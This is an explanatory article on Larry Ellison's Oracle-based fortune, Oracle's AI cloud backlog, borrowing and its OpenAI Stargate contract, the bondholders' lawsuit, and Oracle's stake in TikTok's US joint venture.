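# Larry Ellison and AI: his Oracle fortune, Stargate, TikTok and AI surveillance

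## Oracle's cloud contracts and the rise and fall of Ellison's fortune

Larry Ellison, an 82-year-old American businessman, co-founded the software company Oracle in 1977 and was its chief executive until 2014. In its proxy statement to shareholders, Oracle (2025) identifies him as executive chair and chief technology officer. Two chief executives, Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia, have managed the company day to day since September 2025, when Oracle promoted them and their predecessor, Safra Catz, became executive vice chair of the board. Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle's stock, which makes up most of his wealth.

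Oracle made its name with databases, the software in which banks, airlines and governments keep their records. For decades it sold licences for software that customers ran on their own machines, then charged for yearly support. That business is still large, but it has stopped growing. Oracle (2026) reported revenue of $67.4 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026. Software brought in $24.5 billion of it, down 1%. Cloud applications, which are business programs used over the internet, brought in $15.9 billion. Cloud infrastructure, which is rented computing power, brought in $18.1 billion, up 77%.

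AI accounts for that growth. Companies that train and run large models need hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and many would rather rent them than build data centres. Oracle equips data centres and charges customers to use the equipment. It generally doesn't own the buildings or the land, Catz told analysts, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*.

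Backlog, which Oracle reports as remaining performance obligations, is the value of signed contracts that a company has yet to deliver and book as revenue, before subtracting the costs of delivery. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025) shows $8.14 billion of cash from operations and $8.50 billion of capital spending in the quarter that ended in August 2025, so free cash flow was about minus $0.36 billion. In the same quarter of 2024, it was plus $5.1 billion.

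### September 2025

On 9 September 2025 Oracle (2025) published its results for the quarter that ended in August. Revenue rose 12% to $14.9 billion, earnings per share fell 2%, and Constellation Research called the quarter a miss in its headline. But the backlog reached $455 billion, up 359% from about $99 billion a year earlier. Catz attributed the increase to four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers. Oracle's later growth figures imply a backlog of roughly $138 billion at the end of May 2025, so most of the increase came in a single quarter. The OpenAI contract, worth about $300 billion, is nearly as large as that quarter's entire increase.

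Catz also forecast that cloud infrastructure revenue would reach $18 billion in fiscal 2026, then $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion in the following four years. She said most of that revenue was already in the backlog.

The next day Oracle's closing share price rose 36%, from $241.51 to $328.33. The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Ellison's gain at $101 billion and his fortune at $393 billion, ahead of Elon Musk's $385 billion (Burleigh, 2026, *Oracle’s Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires*). Ellison was briefly the richest person in the world.

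Readers can check the estimate using Oracle's quarterly filing, which lists 2,841,714,000 shares outstanding on 5 September 2025. Forty percent of that is about 1.137 billion shares.

- Before the jump: 1.137 billion × $241.51 ≈ $274.5 billion
- After the jump: 1.137 billion × $328.33 ≈ $373.2 billion
- Gain: about $98.7 billion

The result is a little over $2 billion below Bloomberg's figure. Rounding can explain the gap, because a 41% stake gives almost exactly $101 billion. The one-day gain therefore came almost entirely from the rise in Oracle's share price. The same calculation puts Oracle stock at about 95% of the $393 billion.

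Ellison soon lost the lead, as Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune fell by $34 billion over the following two days. J. Bradford DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Fortune* that the cause was "second thoughts" about the OpenAI deal. Such doubts were reasonable because the rise in Oracle's backlog depended heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay about $60 billion a year.

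### The record since then

Oracle's backlog grew in every later quarter, and so did the business it was supposed to expand. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion in December 2025, with new commitments from Meta and Nvidia. It reported $553 billion in March 2026 and $638 billion in June. The latest figure, published on 10 September 2026, is $664 billion (Oracle, 2026).

| Quarter ended | Backlog | Total revenue | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Growth of cloud infrastructure on the year before |
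|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455bn | $14.9bn | $3.3bn | 55% |
| November 2025 | $523bn | $16.1bn | $4.1bn | 68% |
| February 2026 | $553bn | $17.2bn | $4.9bn | 84% |
| May 2026 | $638bn | $19.2bn | $5.8bn | 93% |
| August 2026 | $664bn | $19.3bn | $7.4bn | 121% |

Oracle's shares fell despite the strong figures in this table. They had peaked at $345 in September 2025, and closed at $223.01 on 10 December, just before the November-quarter results came out. The next day they closed at $198.85, down nearly 11%. These prices come from BFA Law, which represents shareholders suing Oracle and so has an interest in emphasizing the drop. The firm plausibly attributes the fall to Oracle raising its spending plans without raising its revenue forecast for fiscal 2026, and adding only $4 billion to its forecast for fiscal 2027. Ellison held 1.137 billion shares, so his stake lost about $27 billion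 in value that day.

Ellison's fortune partly recovered before falling sharply again in the summer of 2026. *Forbes*, which keeps its own list, put it at $296.6 billion on 2 June 2026, second in the world, and at $137.7 billion on 22 November, twelfth. Both figures appear in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Forbes* (2026), which adds that about $40 billion of the loss came in the last three months. The other $119 billion or so, nearly half of the fall from the September 2025 peak, must therefore have gone between early June and late August. If Oracle stock explains the whole loss since June, the shares were trading at around $240 at the start of that month, about where they had stood before the September 2025 jump.

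On 20 November 2026, Oracle's shares fell another 7.5% to about $102, their lowest since January 2024. Ellison's fortune fell by $10.9 billion that day to $139 billion, according to Bloomberg's index, and he dropped out of its top ten, below three of the Walmart heirs. At $102 a share, his Oracle stake is worth about $116 billion. That is about 83% of his fortune, down from 95% at the peak, mainly because the stake has lost so much value.

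### Why the shares fell while the backlog grew

Much of the revenue from Oracle's contracts was years away. Of the $455 billion it had under contract in August 2025, Oracle expected in its filing to recognize about 10%, or roughly $46 billion, as revenue within twelve months. It expected another 25% in the second and third years and 34% in the fourth and fifth. The remaining 31%, some $141 billion, would come after August 2030.

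Timing can't fully explain why Oracle's shares more than halved, though, because the revenue due within three years had roughly doubled. On the September 2026 earnings call, Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, said that about half of the backlog would become revenue within 36 months, according to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report of the call by 龙. That is about $332 billion of the $664 billion backlog, compared with $159 billion, or 35% of $455 billion, a year earlier.

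Oracle met its cloud infrastructure revenue forecast for fiscal 2026, but its capital spending was about $20 billion more than planned. In September 2025, it forecast $18 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue and, as Constellation Research reported at the time, about $35 billion of capital spending. Revenue came in at $18.1 billion. Oracle ended the year with operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion, which together imply capital spending of $55.7 billion. Some of the extra money presumably paid for capacity that will earn revenue later, under contracts Oracle signed after making the forecast, but Oracle had already spent the cash and investors had to wait for that revenue.

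Oracle's capital spending has kept climbing. It was $27.4 billion in the twelve months to August 2025, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. A year later Oracle spent $28.5 billion in a single quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Free cash flow that quarter was minus $5.4 billion, even though operating cash flow had nearly tripled. Oracle plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, against total revenue of at least $90 billion. Customers who pay in advance or supply their own chips will cover part of the cost, and Maxson said Oracle's own net cash outlay should stay at or below $70 billion.

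Besides borrowing, Oracle raised money by selling $20 billion of new shares in the quarter that ended in August 2026. The new shares reduce existing shareholders' portion of any profit the contracts eventually make. Ellison, as the largest shareholder, bears more of this dilution than anyone else.

The rating agency S&P attributes about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog to OpenAI, Коммерсантъ reports, and warns that Oracle could be left with data-centre leases that are hard to exit if OpenAI has trouble paying. An investor who doubts the OpenAI contract should discount the backlog heavily. New customers do little to offset that risk, since the $26 billion that Oracle added in the August 2026 quarter is under a tenth of the roughly $319 billion that S&P's estimate implies for OpenAI.

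Oracle's managers have a serious counterargument. Magouyrk said on the September call that every GPU contract up for renewal in the quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20% higher price, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Customers were using 97.9% of the GPUs. If old chips keep their value this well, the equipment will earn money for longer than sceptics assume. Maxson argued that each project produces a great deal of free cash once it is running, so the negative figures reflect how many projects are still being built at once. The backlog beat analysts' average forecast of $618 billion, and the shares initially rose almost 4% in after-hours trading following the report, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026).

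The renewal figures are good evidence about demand for computing but weaker evidence about the large contracts, because chips that were four years old in 2026 went into service before those contracts existed, and in much smaller numbers. The figures also don't show whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle's shares were at $102 ten weeks after the call, so investors seem to have given more weight to doubts about OpenAI's ability to pay.

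### Pledged shares and the Warner Bros. guarantee

Ellison is further exposed because he borrows against his stock, pledging shares as security for personal debts. Pledging lets an owner raise cash without selling, and so keep the votes and defer tax on the gain. But if the share price falls, lenders can ask for more security or repayment. If the borrower can't provide either, they can sell the shares, usually at a bad time for other shareholders.

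In September 2026 Ellison registered a plan to sell up to 50 million Oracle shares, worth about $7.5 billion, or $150 each, according to the wire report *Oracle's Larry Ellison Cancels $7.5 Bln Stock Sale Plan* (2026). He withdrew it one day after it became public, and Oracle gave no explanation, as Tiarsmith (2026) noted in *Larry Ellison Cancels Plan To Sell $7.5 Billion In Oracle Stock*. He may have withdrawn it because investors could be worried by a founder selling shares while his company was also selling new ones.

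News emerged later that month that Ellison had pledged 67 million more Oracle shares for personal loans. The German report *Verpfändung* (2026) gives this figure and adds that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record. wallstreetONLINE's *Ellison verpfändet noch mehr Oracle-Anteile* (2026) values the additional shares at $9.2 billion, or about $137 each. They amount to roughly 6% of his holding. By 20 November, the share price had fallen to $102, which reduced the value of the lenders' collateral by a quarter in two months, to $6.8 billion.

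Much of Ellison's recent need for cash comes from his family's media business. In December 2025 he personally guaranteed about $40.4 billion of the funding for a bid for Warner Bros. Discovery by Paramount, which his son David runs. *Ellison verschuldet sich für Warner, statt Oracle-Aktien zu verkaufen* (Dobler, 2026) reported in October that Ellison raised funds for the purchase by borrowing rather than selling Oracle shares. The security for those loans included his shares in Tesla and SpaceX, according to *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026). Pledging those shares spreads the risk a little, since a fall in Oracle alone wouldn't affect them, but it also ties up assets that Ellison could otherwise have used to support his Oracle loans.

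Ellison's guarantee is fixed at $40.4 billion, so it becomes a larger share of his fortune as the fortune shrinks. It is about a tenth of the $393 billion listed in Bloomberg's index in September 2025 and 29% of the $139 billion listed there on 20 November 2026.

Oracle's board has tolerated the pledging for years. The company's proxy statements have described a committee that reviews the loans, compares the number of pledged shares with Oracle's total shares outstanding, and considers whether Ellison could repay the loans without giving up the pledged shares. For most of the past decade he clearly could, because his unpledged shares were worth far more than his debts. But he would rely largely on those unpledged shares to repay the loans, and they lose value when the pledged ones do.

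## Oracle's role in Stargate and how it is paid for

The value of the Oracle shares that Ellison has pledged depends heavily on one customer, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Oracle serves OpenAI mainly through Stargate, a programme of AI data centres.

### The announcement of 21 January 2025

Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House on his first full day back in office, joined by Ellison, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI said that day that a new company, the Stargate Project, intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Oracle was one of the four initial investors, with SoftBank, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. It was also a technology partner, along with Nvidia,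 Microsoft and the chip designer Arm.

The $500 billion was a target, and the partners still had to raise most of it. Ellison said that construction had begun before the announcement at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, where ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up.

Ellison also said AI could detect early cancers from traces of tumour in the blood, then help design a vaccine for the individual patient, which robots could make in about 48 hours. He hoped people might use the computing power this way, but Oracle's revenue from Stargate doesn't depend on it.

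OpenAI now uses the name "Stargate" for more than the company that was announced that day, including for sites that other firms own and finance. Oracle's big contract is with OpenAI directly, and the money for Oracle's sites comes from Oracle, property developers and the developers' banks. The total cost of all Stargate sites therefore doesn't show how much of the $500 billion the Stargate company has spent.

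### Who builds, who pays and who loses

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, shows how the arrangement works. A subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital is building it, and Oracle will be the main tenant, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle's commitment to lease the site helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026). Oracle's part is to install the chips and run the computing, which OpenAI rents. OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover what Oracle owes its landlord and chip suppliers, and the landlord uses Oracle's rent to repay the banks.

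If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) warns that if a key customer can't pay, Oracle could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space", along with the related equipment and financing. Its leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price, so it could owe rent on a building after the customer's contract ends. The developer and its banks would be safe as long as Oracle kept paying.

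Oracle could try to rent the computers to somebody else. The high renewal prices for its older chips suggest that it would find takers, at least in a strong market. Its chances would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If OpenAI had lost customers to a rival, the rival would probably want the capacity. If demand for AI had fallen generally, Oracle would have to find new tenants for several enormous sites while other owners were also looking for tenants. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare machines for their own services, an option that Oracle largely lacks. S&P makes this comparison, according to 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

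Some newer contracts put less of Oracle's money at risk. Oracle says customers prepaid for the chips, or bought and supplied them, in most of the large AI contracts that expanded its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026. The backlog grew by about $114 billion in those six months. If one of these customers failed, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings, but it would have much less money tied up in chips. These contracts came after the $300 billion OpenAI deal, so they are weak evidence of how well Oracle protected itself in that deal.

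A late site earns Oracle nothing until it is finished, because Oracle generally books cloud revenue as it delivers the service. Oracle also says in its filing that late components could leave it paying to operate capacity that doesn't yet bring in revenue, and could in some cases expose it to penalties. The lease determines who pays the rent on a late building, a question Oracle has already raised in New Mexico.

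### The OpenAI contract

Oracle and OpenAI signed their $300 billion, five-year contract in September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026). Press reports at the time said the contract would start in 2027 and cover 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, which OpenAI had announced that July as an addition to Abilene.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Its average bill from Oracle, $60 billion a year, is about three times that. OpenAI has almost certainly grown since, and its payments should rise gradually as Oracle hands over capacity. But OpenAI must also pay staff and other suppliers. If it spent half its revenue on Oracle, it would need $120 billion a year to cover that bill, six times the 2025 figure.

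The contract also looks unfavourable for OpenAI per gigawatt. Sixty billion dollars a year for 4.5 gigawatts is about $13.3 billion per gigawatt. Friar reported that OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025, which works out at roughly $10.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, OpenAI would lose money on Oracle's capacity even if it had no other costs. The calculation is rough because it compares annualized revenue with total capacity, some of which OpenAI uses for research. Still, OpenAI has to earn more from each gigawatt or get investors to cover the difference, because adding capacity and customers at the 2025 rate wouldn't pay for the contract.

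Investors have covered the difference so far, but there were signs of caution in summer 2026. 董 reports that lenders cut a planned loan to SoftBank from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found the collateral, SoftBank's OpenAI shares, hard to value. OpenAI had also reportedly put off its stock-market listing until 2027.

Oracle hasn't disclosed how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. S&P's estimate of about half refers to the May 2026 total of $638 billion. *AI Patient Zero*, by Dubitsky (2026), a critic of the company, puts the share at about 45% of the $664 billion reported for August. The two estimates are consistent, since $300 billion is 47% of the first total and 45% of the second. The same sum was 66% of the $455 billion backlog in August 2025. Oracle therefore depends less on OpenAI in relative terms, although the sum at risk has hardly changed.

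### The state of the sites

Oracle said on 20 November 2026 that Abilene was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its Astra model there. That is good evidence that Oracle can deliver a large working site, because OpenAI couldn't have trained a leading model on a half-finished campus. Oracle's next large campus, Shackelford, also in Texas, has all its permits. Oracle expected racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to be handed over in its data halls within weeks. These are Oracle's own descriptions, and a permitted site can still be years from full capacity.

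Project Jupiter, in New Mexico, is a bigger problem. Wheatley reports that it is supposed to come online in 2028 with 2.45 gigawatts. That is more than half of the 4.5 gigawatts in the OpenAI contract, if the two figures measure the same thing. The campus will run on gas-powered fuel cells from Bloom Energy, and the plan for supplying the gas has run into trouble. Local residents have fought the project since at least 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans, according to Peck.

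In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses one side from its obligations when events beyond its control interfere. The lease remains in force, but the notice reserves Oracle's right to delay payments if the campus misses its target date. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice didn't change the financial commitments.

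Both statements can be true, but the notice affects who would pay for a delay. If Oracle withheld rent on an unfinished campus, the developer would still owe interest on its loans. Buyers of that debt seem to have noticed this risk. By November the $18 billion loan was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky. The notice helps Oracle's own creditors because the company may be able to avoid paying for a building it can't use, but a delay would also postpone its revenue.

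In August 2026, OpenAI also signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate. At least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure will support the site, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032.

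OpenAI is the tenant in Ohio, as Oracle is in New Mexico, and Nvidia bears much of the risk that OpenAI will leave. Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes the site, paying up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell. Evidently SB Energy wanted a financially stronger company to back OpenAI's promise to pay. The lease also adds another large bill for OpenAI during the years of its Oracle contract.

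### Raising the money

A 162% rise in capital spending left Oracle with free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Oracle had already borrowed $43 billion. By July, it had $117 billion of bonds outstanding in Bloomberg's index of US corporate debt. Only Amazon had more among nonfinancial companies, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026).

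S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, on 9 July 2026. One more cut would force some institutions to sell Oracle's bonds, because their rules don't let them hold debt below investment grade. Quirke (2026) reports in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* that S&P admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest. S&P nearly doubled its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit in fiscal 2027, to about $42 billion.

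Oracle responded to such worries at its investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October. It said capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). It forecast free cash flow of at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected it to be negative. Oracle also promised to have net debt below 3.5 times its adjusted annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization by then. It planned to add seven gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, for a total of more than ten by the end of fiscal 2028.

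The cash-flow target depends heavily on OpenAI, which owes Oracle $60 billion in an average year of the contract, twice the target of $30 billion. If OpenAI paid only half its bill and Oracle's costs stayed the same, the whole $30 billion would disappear. Oracle's revenue target for fiscal 2030, at least $225 billion, also depends on OpenAI, whose payments in an average year would make up more than a quarter of it. Oracle left that target unchanged from October 2025, although its backlog had since grown by well over $100 billion. Some of the newer revenue may come after 2030, and customers who bring their own chips presumably pay Oracle less.

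Oracle also limited its new fundraising to $20 billion through May 2030, half in shares and half in debt. The limit excludes the refinancing of old debt and the $20 billion of shares that Oracle had sold over the summer. Oracle may also owe money that the limit doesn't cover. The company said that vendor financing, prepayments and customers' own hardware would reduce its upfront costs, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*. Vendor financing is credit from a supplier, such as a chip maker that lets Oracle install equipment now and pay later. The computers can start earning money before the bill is due, but Oracle still has to pay the supplier if OpenAI doesn't pay Oracle.

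Oracle raised the $20 billion in November. With the summer's share sale, it has raised $40 billion in fiscal 2027, close to the $42 billion deficit that S&P expected for the year. If S&P is right, little of the money will be left for the first half of fiscal 2028, when Oracle still expects to spend more than it takes in. Oracle would then depend heavily on vendor financing and customers' money. The deficit may be smaller, since Oracle's free cash flow was only minus $5.4 billion in the first quarter. Oracle took in $23 billion from operations in that quarter, against net income of $4.7 billion. Prepayments probably explain part of the difference, and if so, Oracle has already collected some cash for work it still has to do.

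Maxson, the chief financial officer, called the $20 billion the last Oracle would need in this round of investment. Oracle's earlier fundraising plans give some reason for caution. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise up to $50 billion and said it didn't expect to issue more bonds that calendar year. In June it added $20 billion to its plans, and about half of the November fundraising was debt. Oracle's spending plans had grown in the meantime, and they could grow again if it signs more large contracts.

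Critics think the debt figures understate the problem. Dubitsky counts $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases, and argues that Oracle's rating should be six notches lower. Treating all of those commitments as debt is too harsh, because many of the leases are for buildings that will earn revenue once they open. They still matter, though, because Oracle owes the money whether or not OpenAI pays. Credit investors have also become much more worried. In mid-November, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost about $3 a year, up from less than 60 cents 12 months earlier.

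### The "fully funded" statement and the bondholders' suit

On 20 November, the day its shares fell to about $102, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It said that the vendor financing was in place and that any further talks with suppliers were only about additional options. It also said that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, but didn't identify any. Oracle posted the statement one minute after the US markets closed, and its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

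The statement is plausible as a claim about Oracle's ability to build what it promised, given the $40 billion it had just raised and the progress at Abilene. It doesn't address whether OpenAI can pay for the computing, which S&P identified as a key credit risk. "Fully funded" also depends on forecasts of construction costs and of cash from other customers, and Oracle has had to revise its spending forecasts before.

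Bondholders are suing Oracle over its disclosures when it sold $18 billion of notes in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Is Sued Over Disclosures Tied to 2025 Bond Offering* (2026) reports that the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, which bought some of the notes, filed a proposed class action in state court in Manhattan in January 2026. The pension plan alleges that Oracle failed to disclose its need for a "significant amount of additional debt". The defendants include Ellison, Catz, the chief accounting officer Maria Smith and 16 banks that underwrote the sale.

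The bondholders' case against Oracle relies on the order of events set out in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). Oracle sold the notes about two weeks after signing the OpenAI contract. About seven weeks after the sale, $38 billion of loans followed for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that serve the contract. The offering documents warned that Oracle "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". The bondholders say "may" was misleading because Oracle was already planning to borrow. They also allege that the documents hid Oracle's "heavy dependence" on building data centres for OpenAI.

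On 2 December 2026 Justice Andrew Borrok refused Oracle's request to dismiss the case. He found that the bondholders had plausibly alleged that Oracle misled investors about its overall credit and the value of the notes, according to 中财网's *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026). Oracle had attributed the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts", and Borrok reportedly wrote that it "could not speak a half-truth" in this way. At this stage a court asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so Borrok hasn't found that Oracle misled anyone, and Oracle can still contest the facts.

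The bondholders are suing under the Securities Act of 1933, so they have to prove less than they would in a fraud case. They generally must show that the offering documents contained an important misstatement or omission, but not that Oracle intended to deceive them. Oracle's defence may be helped by its warning about future borrowing and by newspaper reports of the OpenAI contract published before the notes went on sale. But a general warning protects Oracle less if its internal documents show that it had already planned the borrowing.

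The case can now move to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. Ehsan notes that this could make details of the OpenAI contract public. Investors could then learn how much of the backlog comes from OpenAI, and perhaps what Oracle can claim if OpenAI stops paying.

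## Ellison, the Trump administration and the TikTok deal

Oracle's 15% stake in TikTok's American business depended on President Trump, unlike its contract with OpenAI, which is a private agreement between the two companies. Trump approved the TikTok sale and kept the Justice Department from enforcing a ban in the meantime. Critics see the stake as a reward for Ellison's support.

### Fundraising, the 2020 election and access

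In February 2020 Trump held a fundraiser at Ellison's estate in Rancho Mirage, California. It cost $100,000 a person, according to Ballou (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*. Brendan Ballou represents three people suing the government over the TikTok deal, and no court has yet tested the filing's allegations. Ellison told *Forbes* soon after the event that he hadn't attended.

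Ellison's donations are weak evidence that he bought Trump's favour. Federal election records show that in 2022 he gave $15 million to a group backing Senator Tim Scott, who later ran against Trump for the Republican nomination. In a filing meant to show that TikTok's buyers had enriched Trump, Ballou lists $16 million from Jeff Yass, founder of the trading firm Susquehanna, and $1.25 million from William Ford, head of the investment firm General Atlantic, but no donation from Ellison.

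The *Washington Post* reported in May 2022 that Ellison had joined a phone call on 14 November 2020 about ways to contest Trump's election defeat. Senator Lindsey Graham, the Fox News host Sean Hannity and Trump's lawyer Jay Sekulow were also on the call. The newspaper cited court documents and a participant, which is fairly strong evidence that Ellison took part but doesn't establish what he said or whether he did anything afterwards.

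Trump has praised Ellison openly since returning to office. When reporters at the Stargate announcement in January 2025 asked whether Elon Musk might buy TikTok, Trump said he would like Ellison to buy it too. That September he said publicly that Oracle and Ellison would have a "big" role in managing the app, according to *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’* (Ma, 2025).

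### How Oracle came to own part of TikTok

Trump first tried to force a sale in his previous term, when he ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, on 14 August 2020 to give up the American business. The next month, Oracle agreed to take 12.5% of a new company and Walmart 7.5%. Trump endorsed the plan, but the parties never completed it.

Oracle did gain TikTok as a cloud customer. By June 2022 TikTok was sending all its American traffic to Oracle's servers. ByteDance then proposed Project Texas, a plan to partner with Oracle, store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. Fortune (2026) observes that the venture that opened in 2026 largely follows that plan and differs mainly in who owns it.

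Project Texas didn't satisfy Congress. Officials feared that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or push propaganda, and President Biden signed a law on 24 April 2024 that required a sale or a ban. From 19 January 2025, app stores and hosting companies could no longer serve TikTok unless ByteDance had completed a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president must find that no foreign adversary controls the app and that no "operational relationship" remains between the American business and ByteDance. Under the law, such a relationship includes cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which picks the videos each user sees, or an agreement to share data.

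Oracle warned investors in June 2024 that the law would make hosting TikTok unlawful, which could hurt its results (Ford, 2024, *Creators aren’t the only ones to lose out from potential TikTok ban*). Fines could reach $5,000 for each American user, which Ballou calculated would total $850 billion for 170 million users.

Trump removed that threat without a sale. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding sale agreements were in place. Trump delayed enforcement four times between January and September 2025 and, according to Ballou, never certified this. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google and Oracle about their continuing business with TikTok. In *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the theory behind these letters would let a president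 nullify Congress's foreign-affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient. Like Apple and Google, Oracle therefore benefited from Trump's handling of the law, months before it became an owner of TikTok.

Trump approved the outline of a sale on 25 September 2025 in *Executive Order 14352* (White House, 2025). He found that the sale would count as a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the detailed agreements, and he suspended enforcement for another 120 days, until 23 January 2026. Vice President JD Vance, who led the government's review, valued the American business at $14 billion, according to PolitiFact's *Trump signs order to facilitate TikTok deal*. Fortune (2025) reported that ByteDance and the investors had signed binding agreements by 19 December. The deal closed on 22 January, a day before the suspension ended.

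Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15% of the TikTok joint venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to the venture's founding statement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. TechInformed reports that a December memo from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, assigned another 30.1% to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors. On these figures, ByteDance and those affiliates together own half of the venture, and 5% is left for other new investors. ByteDance's own share is just below the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as under foreign control.

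Ellison's 40% stake in Oracle gives him an indirect interest of about 6% in the venture. At the official valuation, that interest is worth $840 million, well under 1% of his fortune in November 2026.

Critics argue that $14 billion was far too low. Ballou cites analysts who valued TikTok's American operations at $40 billion to $50 billion, which would make Oracle's share worth $6.0 billion to $7.5 billion instead of $2.1 billion. But part of that difference may be because the buyers got less than those analysts were valuing, since Ballou also argues that ByteDance kept nearly everything important.

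A rival bid is better evidence that the price was low. The businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion for the American assets, and his team says it designed the bid to comply with the law. According to Ballou, Vance's office refused to consider it in early 2025, and the White House told McCourt's team that the government, not ByteDance, would choose the buyer. This account comes from a losing bidder, but it fits Trump's public statements about whom he wanted as owners.

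### What Oracle does and what ByteDance keeps

The founding statement divides the work as follows. It doesn't cover ownership of the algorithm, for which Ballou cites press reports.

| Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Storing American users' data | Oracle, in its US cloud |
| Reviewing the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Retraining and updating the algorithm | The joint venture, using American users' data |
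| Owning the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture |
| Moderating content | The joint venture |
| E-commerce, advertising and marketing | TikTok's global business, through its US companies |

Oracle has less control over the algorithm than the first announcements suggested. The press reported in September 2025 that Oracle would re-create it, and Trump's order assigned the retraining to "trusted security partners". Under the final arrangement, the venture retrains the algorithm and Oracle hosts the result. Oracle has one of the venture's seven board seats, held by Kenneth Glueck, its head of corporate affairs. The chief executive, Adam Presser, came from TikTok. Ellison could still exert influence informally, but these arrangements don't give him control of what Americans see on the app.

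The larger concern about Oracle is a conflict of interest. Oracle owns part of TikTok, sells it computing, and helps check its code for security flaws. If Oracle's inspectors found a serious flaw, reporting it could damage both an investment and a customer. Trump's order addressed a similar risk by calling for a separate agreement to align some investors' financial incentives with the security rules. In a May 2026 letter, Senator Ed Markey asked Oracle for the terms of its code review, to judge whether the safeguards were "meaningful or merely cosmetic" (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

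The administration defends the deal on the grounds that Americans own most of the venture and a board with security expertise runs it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Trump also found that the deal rules out any operational relationship with ByteDance. That finding is hard to reconcile with the law, which forbids "any cooperation" on operating the algorithm. A licence alone might comply if ByteDance handed over the software and then withdrew. But TikTok's global business still sells the advertising and keeps the American app working with the rest of the network, and Chew, who runs that business, sits on the venture's board.

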